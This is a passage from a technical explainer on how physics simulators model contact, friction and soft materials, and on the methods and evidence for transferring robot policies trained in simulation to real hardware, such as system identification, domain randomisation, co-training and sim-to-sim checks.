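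Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers, so the evidence came after deployment. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the usual practice of starting a new type of vehicle on a small scale and expanding if no surprises occur. A robot maker could do the same, but its first customers would face risks that nobody had measured.

### What a clean record covers

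A confidence interval accounts for luck in the trials but not for differences between the test conditions and those where the robot will be used. In Baik and Lee's mug test, the 95 per cent interval for the π0.5 version's success rate is 53 to 89 per cent in the mock kitchen and 0 to 28 per cent in a real home. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence about other roads.

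A bound on the rate of harm can be wrong if the test leaves out rare conditions, even when it otherwise resembles ordinary use. Suppose the test uses only dry floors, but one job in 100 takes place on a wet floor, and the robot causes harm in one of every 100 of those jobs. Wet floors alone would then lead to harm in one of every 10,000 jobs overall, and 30,000 dry-floor trials without harm would not reveal it.

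Retraining also ends the guarantee, because the new version may have a different p. The towel-folding checkpoints came from a single training run, and their success rates differed by 36 points. *Physical AI* counts even smaller changes, such as a new control rate or a change in how many past observations the policy receives, as altering the system under test. Old trials remain useful as background evidence, but a developer who wants the same guarantee for the new version, without further assumptions, has to run another 30,000. Developers who change a policy every few weeks will rarely have time to finish those trials before the next change.

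The trials needed to support a claim about injuries may be impossible to run. Kalra and Paddock's formula for estimating a failure rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. Breaking 96 mugs is a modest expense, but estimating an injury rate this precisely would mean hurting about 96 people. Testers can instead wait for dangerous situations to arise by themselves, but then most trials add little evidence. If someone reaches across the robot's path in 30 of 30,000 trials and nobody gets hurt, the harm rate for that situation could still be as high as one in 10.

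Supervised trials also leave it unclear whether the robot would have injured someone, because an operator will stop it if it is about to hit a person. Counting a stopped trial as safe overstates the robot's safety, but if every stop counts as an injury, 30,000 trials without one become very unlikely. Simulation avoids real injuries and lets testers stage dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correct for the difference afterwards, a method called importance sampling. But a simulated collision is useful evidence about injury only if the simulator gets the contact force roughly right.

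## How do physics simulators compute contact and soft materials, and where do they err?

A physics simulator calculates motion in short time steps, typically a few thousandths of a second. While nothing touches, the calculation is ordinary mechanics, and the popular simulators give largely the same results. They differ mainly in how they handle contact, which also causes many of their errors. When a real gripper holds a mug, both surfaces deform slightly and press on each other through microscopic bumps. Computing this would take too long, so most robot simulators treat objects as rigid, or nearly so, and apply a few simple rules for contact.

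### One time step

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains how these rules work. Suppose a mug stands on a table and the simulator takes steps of two milliseconds. For each pair of nearby objects, the simulator computes their closest points, the gap d between them and the direction in which they would push each other apart. The usual methods need convex shapes, which have no hollows, so simulators often build a mug from several convex pieces.

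The simulator then works out v_free, the velocity that everything would have at the end of the step if there were no contact. Gravity alone would give the mug a downward speed of about 2 centimetres a second and sink it 0.04 millimetres into the table. A program called the solver finds contact forces f that prevent this, and the simulator updates the velocities v and positions q:

v_new = v_free + M⁻¹ Jᵀ f Δt

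q_new = q + v_new Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step, M contains the masses and rotational inertias, and J relates the motion of objects and robot joints to the motion at the contact points. For the resting mug, the answer is an upward force equal to its weight.

The forces have to obey two rules. The non-penetration condition is

f_n ≥ 0, d_new ≥ 0 and f_n · d_new = 0,

where f_n is the force pushing the surfaces apart and d_new is the gap after the step. The table can push the mug but not pull it, the two can't overlap, and the table pushes only if they touch. Coulomb's law limits the friction force f_t:

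|f_t| ≤ μ f_n,

where μ is the friction coefficient. If the surfaces stick, friction takes whatever value within this limit stops them from sliding. If they slide, friction is at the limit and acts against the motion.

### Why rigid contact with friction is hard to solve

Each contact can separate, stick or slide, and each case has its own equations. The forces depend on which case applies and also determine it, so the solver has to find both at once. It also has to solve all the contacts together, because pressing harder with one finger of a robot hand changes the load on the others, and the load sets the friction limit. If the hand touches an object at ten points, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of cases.

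Solvers don't try every combination, but they have no reliable shortcut because the contact problem isn't convex. In a convex problem, a program can keep improving its guess until no small change helps, and that solution is the best one overall. According to Beker and colleagues, no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve the full contact problem efficiently.

The rules can also allow more than one answer. When a box stands on four corners, they fix the floor's total push but not each corner's share. The box stays still however the push is divided, but a simulated force sensor's reading under one corner would depend on the solver.

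### How the main engines simplify the problem

MuJoCo, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind, replaces the full contact problem with a convex one that always has exactly one solution. As a result, surfaces can push on each other while they move apart, so a box sliding across a table rises slightly. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) gives this gap as the friction coefficient times the sliding speed times the time step. For a coefficient of 0.4, a speed of 1 metre a second and a step of 1 millisecond, the gap is 0.4 millimetres. MuJoCo also makes contact soft, so objects sink into each other a little under load, and surfaces must slip slightly to sustain friction.

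The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation defends this choice on the grounds that all real materials deform and that designers often make robot fingers soft on purpose. It adds that an object pushed sideways on a soft surface should rise a little as it starts to slide. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo derives the amount of softness from the objects' inertia, which makes the equations easier to solve but has no basis in the material. Real materials do deform, but MuJoCo gives a rubber finger and a steel one the same default softness unless someone changes the settings.

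Drake, another robotics simulator, solves a similar convex problem but sets the softness in a more physical way. NVIDIA's PhysX treats contact as rigid and corrects the forces one contact at a time, for a set number of passes. Newton, a newer open-source simulator, offers a choice of solvers, including Kamino and a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. Kamino solves a convex problem, uses the result to estimate the term that the convex version leaves out, and repeats. Its method comes from *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024).

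| Solver | Treatment of contact | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX | Rigid; corrects one contact at a time for a set number of passes | Inaccurate forces if the passes run out; violent separation of overlapping objects |
| MuJoCo | Soft; solves all contacts together as one convex problem | Held objects creep and sliding objects rise |
| Drake | Like MuJoCo, with softness closer to that of real materials | The same kinds of error, depending on the chosen stiffness |
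| Kamino | Rigid, with the full friction law; solves a series of convex problems | May fail to reach a solution |

### A block that creeps out of the gripper

Suppose two fingers hold a 200-gram block, each pressing with a force N. Under Coulomb's law, the block stays put if

2μN ≥ mg,

where mg is its weight, about 2 newtons. With μ = 0.4, each finger has to press with at least 2.5 newtons. At 5 newtons the grip has a twofold margin, and the block should stay there indefinitely.

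In a softened simulator it slides down. The acceleration of the block is roughly a blend of two values,

a = (1 − s) g − s b v,

where g is the acceleration of free fall, v is the block's downward speed, b sets how strongly contact damps the slipping, and s, just below 1, sets how firm the contact is. (This adapts an approximation of MuJoCo's contact rule from Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*.) The block settles at the speed where a is zero:

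v = (1 − s) g / (s b).

With s = 0.95 and b = 100 per second, the block creeps about 5 millimetres a second, or 5 centimetres in ten seconds. Neither N nor μ appears in the formula, so squeezing harder or raising the friction coefficient doesn't slow it. Beker and colleagues describe the same effect with a pen, which slips however hard the fingers press. Raising s to 0.999 cuts the creep to 0.1 millimetres a second but makes the equations harder to solve accurately. A tester who saw the block fall could easily blame the policy for a weak grip.

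A solver like the one in PhysX makes corrections one at a time, which works well for a single block but converges slowly when a heavy object rests on a light one. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000-kilogram cube resting on a 1-gram cube, solvers of this kind reached their limit on passes before finding a valid answer. Some solvers also replace the circular friction limit with a square one to simplify the equations. Friction can then be 41 per cent too strong along the square's diagonals, and a cube that should slide in a straight line drifts sideways.

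### Comparing solvers with each other

Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt several solvers inside one program with shared collision detection, so that differences would come from the contact calculation. They extended a 2019 comparison by Horak and Trinkle, which also assessed contact models separately from the algorithms that solve them. For a sliding cube, only the solver that used the full friction law closely matched the energy loss calculated by hand. The convex version made the cube bounce, and its error grew in proportion to the time step.

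Le Lidec and colleagues also simulated a four-legged robot. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of solver hardly affected its walking speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the solvers soon produced different speeds. The convex and full friction laws agree while the feet stick, which they mostly do on grippy ground. On slippery ground the feet often slide, and the two laws then give different results. Even the solver that used the full law sometimes reached its iteration limit on the slippery ground. The team concluded that no existing method was fully satisfactory.

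They compared the solvers against Coulomb's friction law, which only approximates how real surfaces behave, so a solver that follows the law more closely may not predict a real robot's motion better.

### Comparing simulators with real impacts

Acosta and colleagues measured this directly, using 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned the friction, stiffness and damping in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet (an engine that originated in computer graphics) to reproduce the recordings as closely as possible.

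| Simulator | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

These average errors are small for a tumbling cube, but the errors on some tosses were large. Occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one had bounced, and came to rest on a different face. All three simulators did poorly on some tosses, often when an edge or corner struck the table. The team tuned and scored the simulators on the same tosses, so the errors on new ones could be larger. Drake has also changed its contact solver since then.

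They also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, over the 50 milliseconds around landing. Both simulators reproduced the vertical motion well. Both did worse when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, because the simulated body twisted more than the real one. A real foot touches the ground over an area and can resist twisting, but both simulators used contact points, which can't resist it.

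*Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes robot arms striking objects at several points that should touch at once. But vibration and slight differences in timing make the motion just after impact unpredictable from one repetition to the next, while a rigid simulator computes the same motion every time from the same starting conditions.

### The can that flew out of the basket

Some errors come from faults in the simulator's code. In one simulated rollout on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, the policy LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second in one four-millisecond step, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

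*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced such failures to collision detection in PhysX. A fixed threshold made PhysX mishandle very small triangles in the basket's thin wall. It then calculated that the can overlapped the wall by about 2 centimetres, when the two were typically 1.5 centimetres apart. PhysX removes an overlap within one four-millisecond step, which in this case requires a speed of 5 metres a second.

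The team then placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, with no robot present. PhysX ejected the can in 91 per cent of them, compared with 5 per cent for MuJoCo, which removes overlaps more gradually. Making the can ten times heavier or giving the solver more passes barely changed the PhysX figure. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates objects reduced the ejections but also affected ordinary contacts. With the limit on throughout, LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task fell from 90 to 50 per cent.

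Correcting the threshold worked better. Over five tasks with thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100, and no can or bowl flew away. On 39 other tasks the correction made no real difference. Benchmarks that run on MuJoCo had few such ejections, but in one of them, LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes placed objects partly inside the floor or table. In RoboLab, which uses PhysX, objects sometimes stuck to a gripper after it had opened.

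### New engines and old settings

Objects with the same friction coefficient can behave differently in different engines. Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison*, a guide for users of NVIDIA's robot-learning software, warns that objects can seem "grippier" in PhysX than in the GPU version of MuJoCo. PhysX also suppresses bounces below about half a metre a second by default, while the Newton solvers don't. PhysX can check a fast object's whole path for collisions, which stops it passing through a thin wall between time steps. Newton's check is less thorough, so the guide recommends shorter steps instead. A test report that gives the friction coefficient but not the engine, solver and step length therefore leaves out part of the test conditions.

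Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* describes tests that ran PhysX-trained policies in Newton and Newton-trained policies in PhysX. The developers also ran a walking policy trained in Newton on a real G1 humanoid. These tests are good evidence that the policies tolerate the differences between the engines, but weak evidence that either engine computes forces accurately. Newton's Kamino solver was still in beta and supported only some tasks.

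Other recent work focuses on speed and stability. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) computes each contact force from a formula instead of through repeated passes. In scenes with many contacts, it runs two to three times as fast as MuJoCo's GPU version, with comparable accuracy. *GS-Playground* (2026) keeps contacts rigid and starts each calculation from the previous step's forces, so it needs fewer passes when a contact persists. *CENIC* (2025) sets the step length to control the error that each step introduces.

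Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* adopts MuJoCo's soft formulation. Engines that share a formulation tend to share its errors, so agreement between Genesis World and MuJoCo does little to rule out errors from creep.

### Cloth, rope, food and liquids

A towel has no fixed shape, so a simulator has to track many points on it. The simplest method, a mass-spring model, joins a grid of small masses with springs. Springs between neighbours resist stretching, diagonal ones resist shearing, and longer ones resist bending. Each spring pulls with a force k(l − l₀), where l is its length, l₀ its resting length and k its stiffness.

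Stiff materials are slow to simulate with masses and springs because a simple solver needs very short time steps. For example, suppose a one-metre cord weighs 100 grams and stretches by 1 per cent under a load of 100 newtons. If it is split into 100 pieces, each has a mass m of 1 gram and a spring stiffness k of 1,000,000 newtons per metre. A simple solver becomes unstable unless its steps are shorter than about √(m/k), which is 0.03 milliseconds here, so it needs more than 30,000 steps per simulated second. Developers can use more elaborate solvers that stay stable over longer steps, or make the simulated cord stretchier than the real one. Halving the length of the pieces also doubles the stiffness each spring needs.

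The finite-element method avoids that dependence. It divides a sponge or towel into a mesh of small tetrahedra or triangles, called elements. It then computes how much each element has deformed and uses a material law to convert that deformation into force. For small deformations, the law can be as simple as stress = E × strain, where E is a stiffness that can be measured in a laboratory. Finer meshes give more accurate solutions but take longer to compute. Large deformations can crush elements until the calculation fails, and simulating the cutting of an apple requires splitting the mesh during the simulation.

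Particle methods work better for materials that split, merge or flow. For water, a simulator can estimate the density around each particle and push particles apart where it is too high. In the material point method, each particle carries mass, velocity and a record of how far its material has deformed. At every step, the simulator transfers these to a grid, computes forces there and uses the results to move the particles. Newton includes a material point solver for grains and for materials that, like dough, keep a new shape after being squashed, and it has separate solvers for cloth. The user still has to supply realistic rules for how the material flows or breaks.

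Rope simulators often use rod models, which store an orientation at each point along the rope so that the simulated rope resists bending and twisting. *DeformX* (2026) connects such a model to Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. *Point It, Strike It* (2026) uses a faster version to teach a robot arm to hit a target with the tip of a rope. This version takes 6,000 steps per simulated second and includes air resistance, which matters at the speed of a swing. The team tested the system with three real ropes and 25 targets, swinging three times at each target. The trials measured how close the tip came to the target, so they tested the rope model and the robot's aim together.

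*Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) compared recordings of real cloth with simulations in MuJoCo, Bullet, Flex and SOFA. The recordings covered one fast and one slow task, each involving contact with a rigid table. The study also measured the simulators' running time and stability. Researchers were already widely using simulated cloth to train robots, but few earlier studies had checked it against real data. Testing at both speeds is useful because settings that fit one may not fit the other. Bending and table friction matter most in a slow fold, while a fast swing also depends on inertia and air resistance.

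### Errors that tuning can and cannot remove

A parameter error is a wrong value in a suitable equation, such as a mug that weighs 300 grams in reality and 200 in the simulator. Someone can fix it by weighing the mug. A model error remains whatever values the tester chooses, because the equations leave something out or distort it. Creep in the softened gripper is a model error as far as friction is concerned, since no friction coefficient stops it. The same is true of Cassie's twisting feet. No friction value at a single contact point can reproduce the resistance of a whole sole. (How developers tune and randomise parameters for training is a separate question.)

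Errors in a simulator's parameters are easy to confuse with errors in its model, because tuning the parameters can hide a model error. Acosta and colleagues measured the real friction between a cube and a table by tilting the surface until the cube slid, and got a coefficient of 0.18. None of the three simulators worked best with that value. Their best-fitting coefficients ranged from 0.10 to 0.36, and were probably compensating for other faults in how each simulator handles impacts.

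Such a value can cause errors in another task. If the gripped block had the same real friction coefficient of 0.18, each finger would need to press with 5.4 newtons. With Bullet's 0.36, simple friction theory gives 2.7 newtons, so a grip with half the necessary force would look safe. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) describes its contact settings as effective simulation parameters rather than measured material properties.

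One way to tell the errors apart is to fit the parameters to some motions and then predict different ones. If sliding, tossing and gripping the same object each need a different friction coefficient, the coefficient is compensating for physics the simulator leaves out. Halving the time step or switching solvers can expose numerical errors, but a result that stays the same may still be wrong. For the cube tosses, shorter time steps did not make any of the simulators more accurate.

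A simulator's accuracy also depends on which measurements it is tuned to match. Acosta and colleagues tuned MuJoCo to match the cube's position and rotation, but its simulated impacts still lasted longer than those in the other simulators and had lower peak forces. A simulator can therefore put an object in roughly the right place but get the impact force wrong, which is a problem when testers use it to estimate damage.

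## How are policies trained in simulation made to work on real robots?

Most walking robots learn to walk in a simulator, even though its contact forces are inaccurate. They usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually changes to increase that reward. A reward for walking might add points for moving at the commanded speed and deduct them for collisions and wasted energy. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a stable walk takes tens of millions of interactions to learn. On a real robot, that would take months of continuous running, with many falls and worn-out parts.

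A policy trained in simulation suits the simulated robot, whose motors may be stronger than the real ones and whose feet may grip better. Developers can make the simulator match the real robot more closely, train the policy to cope with the differences, or do some of both, as most do.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means recording how a robot moves and adjusting the simulator until its motion matches. Suppose the robot is in state x_t (its position, joint angles and speeds) when it receives the command u_t. With physical parameters θ, the simulator predicts the next state as f(x_t, u_t; θ). The best parameters are those with the smallest total squared error:

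θ* = argmin_θ Σ_t ‖x_{t+1} − f(x_t, u_t; θ)‖².

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, adjust a simulator's parameters to match a real legged robot. They hang the robot in the air, so that ground contact doesn't affect the measurements, and swing all its joints back and forth at a rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they send the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters. An evolutionary search repeatedly varies the parameters of the copies that best match the real robot's motion, which takes 10 to 24 hours. For a robot with 12 joints, the search fits 49 parameters: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, and one delay for the whole robot.

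One hip joint on the team's robot, Tytan, behaved as if it had about four times the inertia they expected from the motor and its control software, so testing the motor on a bench would not have been enough.

Policies trained with the fitted values walked on the real robots even though training did not randomise the robots' dynamics. Training still varied the terrain, the ground friction and pushes to the body. The team used the method on three main robots and ten others. One of the main three, the four-legged ANYmal, used 32 per cent less energy to cover a given distance than with earlier methods. Part of that saving probably comes from a new reward that counts electrical losses, so the saving doesn't measure the quality of the fit alone.

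Fitted values can also compensate for errors in one physics engine, as the friction coefficients did in the cube tosses. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) warns that these values may not work in another simulator, which makes it hard for a team to switch.

### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation avoids relying on a single set of values. For each training episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, delay and the colour of the table. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

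J(π) = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E_{π,ξ} [ Σ_t γ^t r_t ] ].

Here ξ is one set of simulator settings, p(ξ) is the distribution the developer draws them from, and r_t is the reward at step t. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The inner average covers rollouts in one simulated world, and the outer average covers all the worlds. The developer hopes the real world will be similar enough to some of them for the policy to work there.

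Domain randomisation goes back to at least 1997. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) credits the idea to Jakobi, who proposed completely randomising whatever in a simulator has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest. Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied it to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot used it to grasp objects in clutter.

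OpenAI used randomisation to train a robot hand, which turned a block to chosen orientations in 2018 and solved a Rubik's cube in 2019. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) widened the randomisation ranges automatically as training went on. Their policy had a memory, so it could respond to how the cube had just moved, and they found signs that it adapted to the particular hand during a run. As well as randomising the simulation, they recorded the real hand's joint movements and fitted the simulated hand to them, which improved performance significantly.

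*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height when training vision-language-action models raised their real-world success more than varying backgrounds or lighting.

### When the ranges are too wide

The 200-gram block from the previous section shows the drawback of wide ranges. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger has to press with about 2.5 newtons. If training includes coefficients as low as 0.05, a policy that never drops the block has to press with about 20 newtons every time, which could crush a paper cup, unless it can estimate how slippery the block is. Similarly, a walking policy that has to stay upright on ice may shuffle across carpet.

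In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback on a real four-legged robot carrying a load equal to a third of its own weight. They compared wider randomisation with two ways of fitting the simulator, one using ordinary recorded movements and the other also using movements chosen to reveal the parameters as clearly as possible. The table gives each policy's error relative to the first row.

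| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following speed commands | Following tilt commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomisation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wider randomisation | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary randomisation, fitted simulator | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary randomisation, simulator fitted with chosen movements | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Wider randomisation helped only with tilting. It did the most harm to the jumps, where the robot has to push off with the right force and cannot try again. But Sobanbabu and colleagues warn that a policy trained with too little variation also copes less well with real conditions.

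Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, studied how to divide limited robot time between measuring and randomising. They used a simulated pendulum and hid its true mass and length from the training program. Without measurements, the policy scored −771 on average (closer to zero is better). Randomising over a range wide enough to include the true pendulum gave −749, which is no real improvement. Ten measured rollouts raised the score to −344, and 50 raised it to −337. Adding randomisation to the measurements made the results worse.

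That is close to the best case for measurement, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator's equations were exactly right. A real robot has play in its gears and other effects that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful there. They recommend measuring whatever can be measured and randomising over the remaining uncertainty, which seems like good advice.

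Training a policy to maximise its average return can also leave it unsafe in some simulated worlds. If the robot falls in 1 per cent of them, the average drops only a little, so training may produce a policy that falls in those worlds but walks faster in the other 99 per cent. Developers can penalise falls more heavily, but a high average still doesn't show that the policy is safe in every world it trained in.

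### Learned motor models and corrections

Some parts of a robot are hard to describe with a few parameters. In the legged robot ANYmal, a command passes through several layers of software, a motor controller and a spring before it turns a joint. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, found that standard mechanics described the rigid legs well, but this chain was nearly impossible to model accurately by hand. They recorded data from the real joints and trained a small neural network to predict the torque each command would produce. This actuator model replaced the simulator's idealised motors.

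Training a policy in the combined simulator took no more than 11 hours on a personal computer. On the real robot, ANYmal, the average speed was off by 2.2 per cent, 1.1 points worse than in simulation. ANYmal also beat its previous speed record by 25 per cent.

A network can also correct the simulator as a whole. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this for a Unitree G1 humanoid that imitates athletes. They first trained policies in simulation, ran them on the real robot and recorded the results. When they replayed the same commands in the simulator, the simulated robot ended up somewhere else. They then trained a second network to output a correction Δa for each command a_t, so that the simulator would reproduce the recording:

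s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t + Δa(s_t, a_t)).

Suppose the real motors are too weak for a jump that the simulated robot can make. The network learns to weaken the simulated leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. The team then trains the policy further in this corrected simulator, where it learns to cope with weak motors. They leave the correction out on the real robot because its motors are already weak.

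The average position error in a real kick fell from 61 to 50 millimetres. In a movement that the correction network had not trained on, it fell from 159 to 112. But the data were hard to collect, because the motions overheated the joint motors. Two robots broke during data collection, and recording hard falls on purpose would presumably break more. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, with 100 clips.

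### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Manipulation policies more often learn by imitating demonstrations, and developers can put simulated and real demonstrations into the same training set. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimise

L = α · L_sim + (1 − α) · L_real,

where each L measures how badly the policy matches the demonstrated actions, and α is the share of training examples that come from simulation. Simulated demonstrations are cheap because software can cut a few dozen human ones into pieces and refit the pieces to new object positions, producing thousands.

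Adding simulated demonstrations to 20 to 50 real ones per task raised average real-world success from 45 to 83 per cent across six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. For moving objects from a counter to a sink, success rose from 44 to 72 per cent. The simulated scenes were only loosely similar to the real ones. Adding only simulated data that predated the real tasks still raised the average to 77 per cent.

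Success depends heavily on α, the share of simulated examples. In one task, the humanoid learned to move a cup from 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. If all the demonstrations are equally long, an even split shows the policy each real one 50 times as often as each simulated one, which can lead it to memorise the 20. The success rate was highest, at 95 per cent, when α was 99 per cent, and fell to 60 per cent at even higher values. When α is 99.9 per cent, each real demonstration appears only about a twentieth as often as a simulated one.

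*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of training set on a humanoid that takes a plug out of a deep bin. With up to three attempts per trial, the policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials after training on simulated data alone, 14 after training on 35 real demonstrations, and 19 after training on both. On the first attempt it succeeded in 12, 14 and 15 trials, so much of the advantage came from retrying. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A larger difference appeared when a person moved the object during the robot's attempt. Policies trained in simulation to recover from such disturbances succeeded on the first attempt in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for one without that training.

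Mixing simulated and real data doesn't always help. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations completed one task in 11 of 20 trials, fewer than after training on simulated data alone. The developers suspect that the simulated and real images still looked too different. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, lists negative transfer, where experience from one setting hurts performance in another, among the problems that remain in current training methods. The effect of mixing also depends on the policy. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a policy called ACT never succeeded at two of the four tasks with any mix, while other policies improved as the developers added simulated data.

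### Why walking came first

*Physical AI* notes that walking policies trained in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training. Manipulation policies usually still need some real data, though there are exceptions, such as SimVLA's mug task. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) also reports manipulation policies that trained entirely in simulation and then ran for hours on real robots.

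Walking policies transfer from simulation to real robots more easily than manipulation policies, partly because a robot can walk without cameras. The policy that Bjelonic and colleagues trained receives 48 numbers, such as joint angles and the body's speed, which are much easier to simulate than a camera image of a cluttered kitchen. For walking, the most important thing to model is the robot's own body, which developers can measure once. A robot that manipulates objects keeps encountering new ones of unknown weight, friction and stiffness, and some are soft or full of liquid.

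Walking also involves simpler contacts than manipulation. A robot's feet touch the ground in a few places and mostly stick, whereas fingers often slide and roll over an object. Contact solvers agree best when contacts are few and stick. Walking also tolerates small errors better. A foot that lands a centimetre off still holds the robot up, and the next step can correct for it, but a plug that is a centimetre off misses the socket. Researchers also had another way to train manipulation, because people can demonstrate it by steering a gripper.

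OpenAI's robot hand was an early example, but it did not face several of these difficulties. It handled a single object that the team had already modelled in detail, and it worked inside a cage where a motion-capture system tracked its fingertips.

### When training exploits the simulator

None of these methods makes a simulator exact, and training pushes a policy towards whatever raises its simulated score, including the simulator's mistakes. Write the simulated score of a policy as

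S(π) = R(π) + e(π),

where R is its real performance and e is the simulator's error for that policy. Choosing the policy with the highest S favours policies with a large positive e. Suppose 100 policies all succeed 60 per cent of the time in reality, and the simulator's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best simulated score will be around 85 per cent, from a policy that is no better than the rest. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it changes the policy step by step in whatever direction raises the score.

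*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Kadian and colleagues that robots in simulation learned to take shortcuts through spaces a real robot couldn't cross.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural-network simulators trained on recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulators were accurate on recordings kept out of training. With policies trained inside some of them, the robot fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes. When the researchers ran the same policies in a physics engine, it fell in all 80 episodes.

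The 10,000 recorded moments did not include any falls, so the networks could not learn from them how falls happen. Training had also moved the failed policies' simulated states and commands far from the recordings, about seven times as far as those of the original developers' policy.

A physics engine has equations to fall back on where it has no data, so it may not fail this badly. But the same thing can happen on a smaller scale if developers check an engine on ordinary motions and training then finds an unusual one that the engine gets wrong. A high score in the training simulator shows that training worked, but it is weak evidence about the real robot. (Policies trained on real data have had less chance to adapt to a simulator's errors, which is one attraction of real-to-sim evaluation.)

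### Running the policy in a second engine

A policy that depends on a quirk of one simulator will often fail in another, so developers usually do a sim-to-sim check, running the finished policy in a different simulator before trying it on hardware. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) tested all its final humanoid policies in a separate MuJoCo simulation with different contact and motor models.

Such a check can also expose an improvement that isn't real. *PhySA* (2026) describes a training method that made a simulated humanoid move more smoothly. When the method's developers changed only the physics engine, the improvement disappeared.

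Passing a test in a second physics engine is less informative than failing one. Developers often give both engines the same description of the robot, so a wrong mass or an overstated motor rating will be wrong in both. Before any correction, the humanoid policies of Gao and colleagues completed every test motion when moved from Isaac Gym to Isaac Sim, which also runs on PhysX, and most of them in Genesis, but the real robot still behaved differently enough to need the correction. Gao and colleagues say that the gap to reality is larger than the gaps between simulators, and attribute it to noisy sensors, inaccurate models of the robot and differences in the motors. Developers who keep revising a policy until it passes in the second engine are also fitting it to that engine's errors.

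A policy that transfers successfully can still be unsafe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a policy can keep its success rate on real hardware while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds. For example, a policy trained in a simulator that understates impact forces may learn to put mugs down hard, because this saves time and the simulated mugs never break. The real robot could then deliver just as many mugs but crack some of them. Testing the policy in a second physics engine would not reveal the problem if that engine understates impact forces to the same degree.

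## How well do scores in a physics simulator predict scores on the real robot?

To measure how well simulator scores predict real ones, testers run paired trials of several policies in the simulator and on the real robot, usually as part of real-to-sim evaluation. Most of these policies were trained without simulated images, so small rendering errors can make them fail even when the simulated physics is accurate.

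### Turning a real scene into a test scene

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) presented SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common laboratory set-ups. They aimed for scenes just realistic enough that better policies would still score higher, without the careful modelling of every surface, lamp and object that an exact replica would need.

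With settings copied from the real controller, the simulated arm missed a Coke can that the real arm picked up. The researchers therefore began with system identification, replaying recorded actions and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper nearly followed its recorded path.

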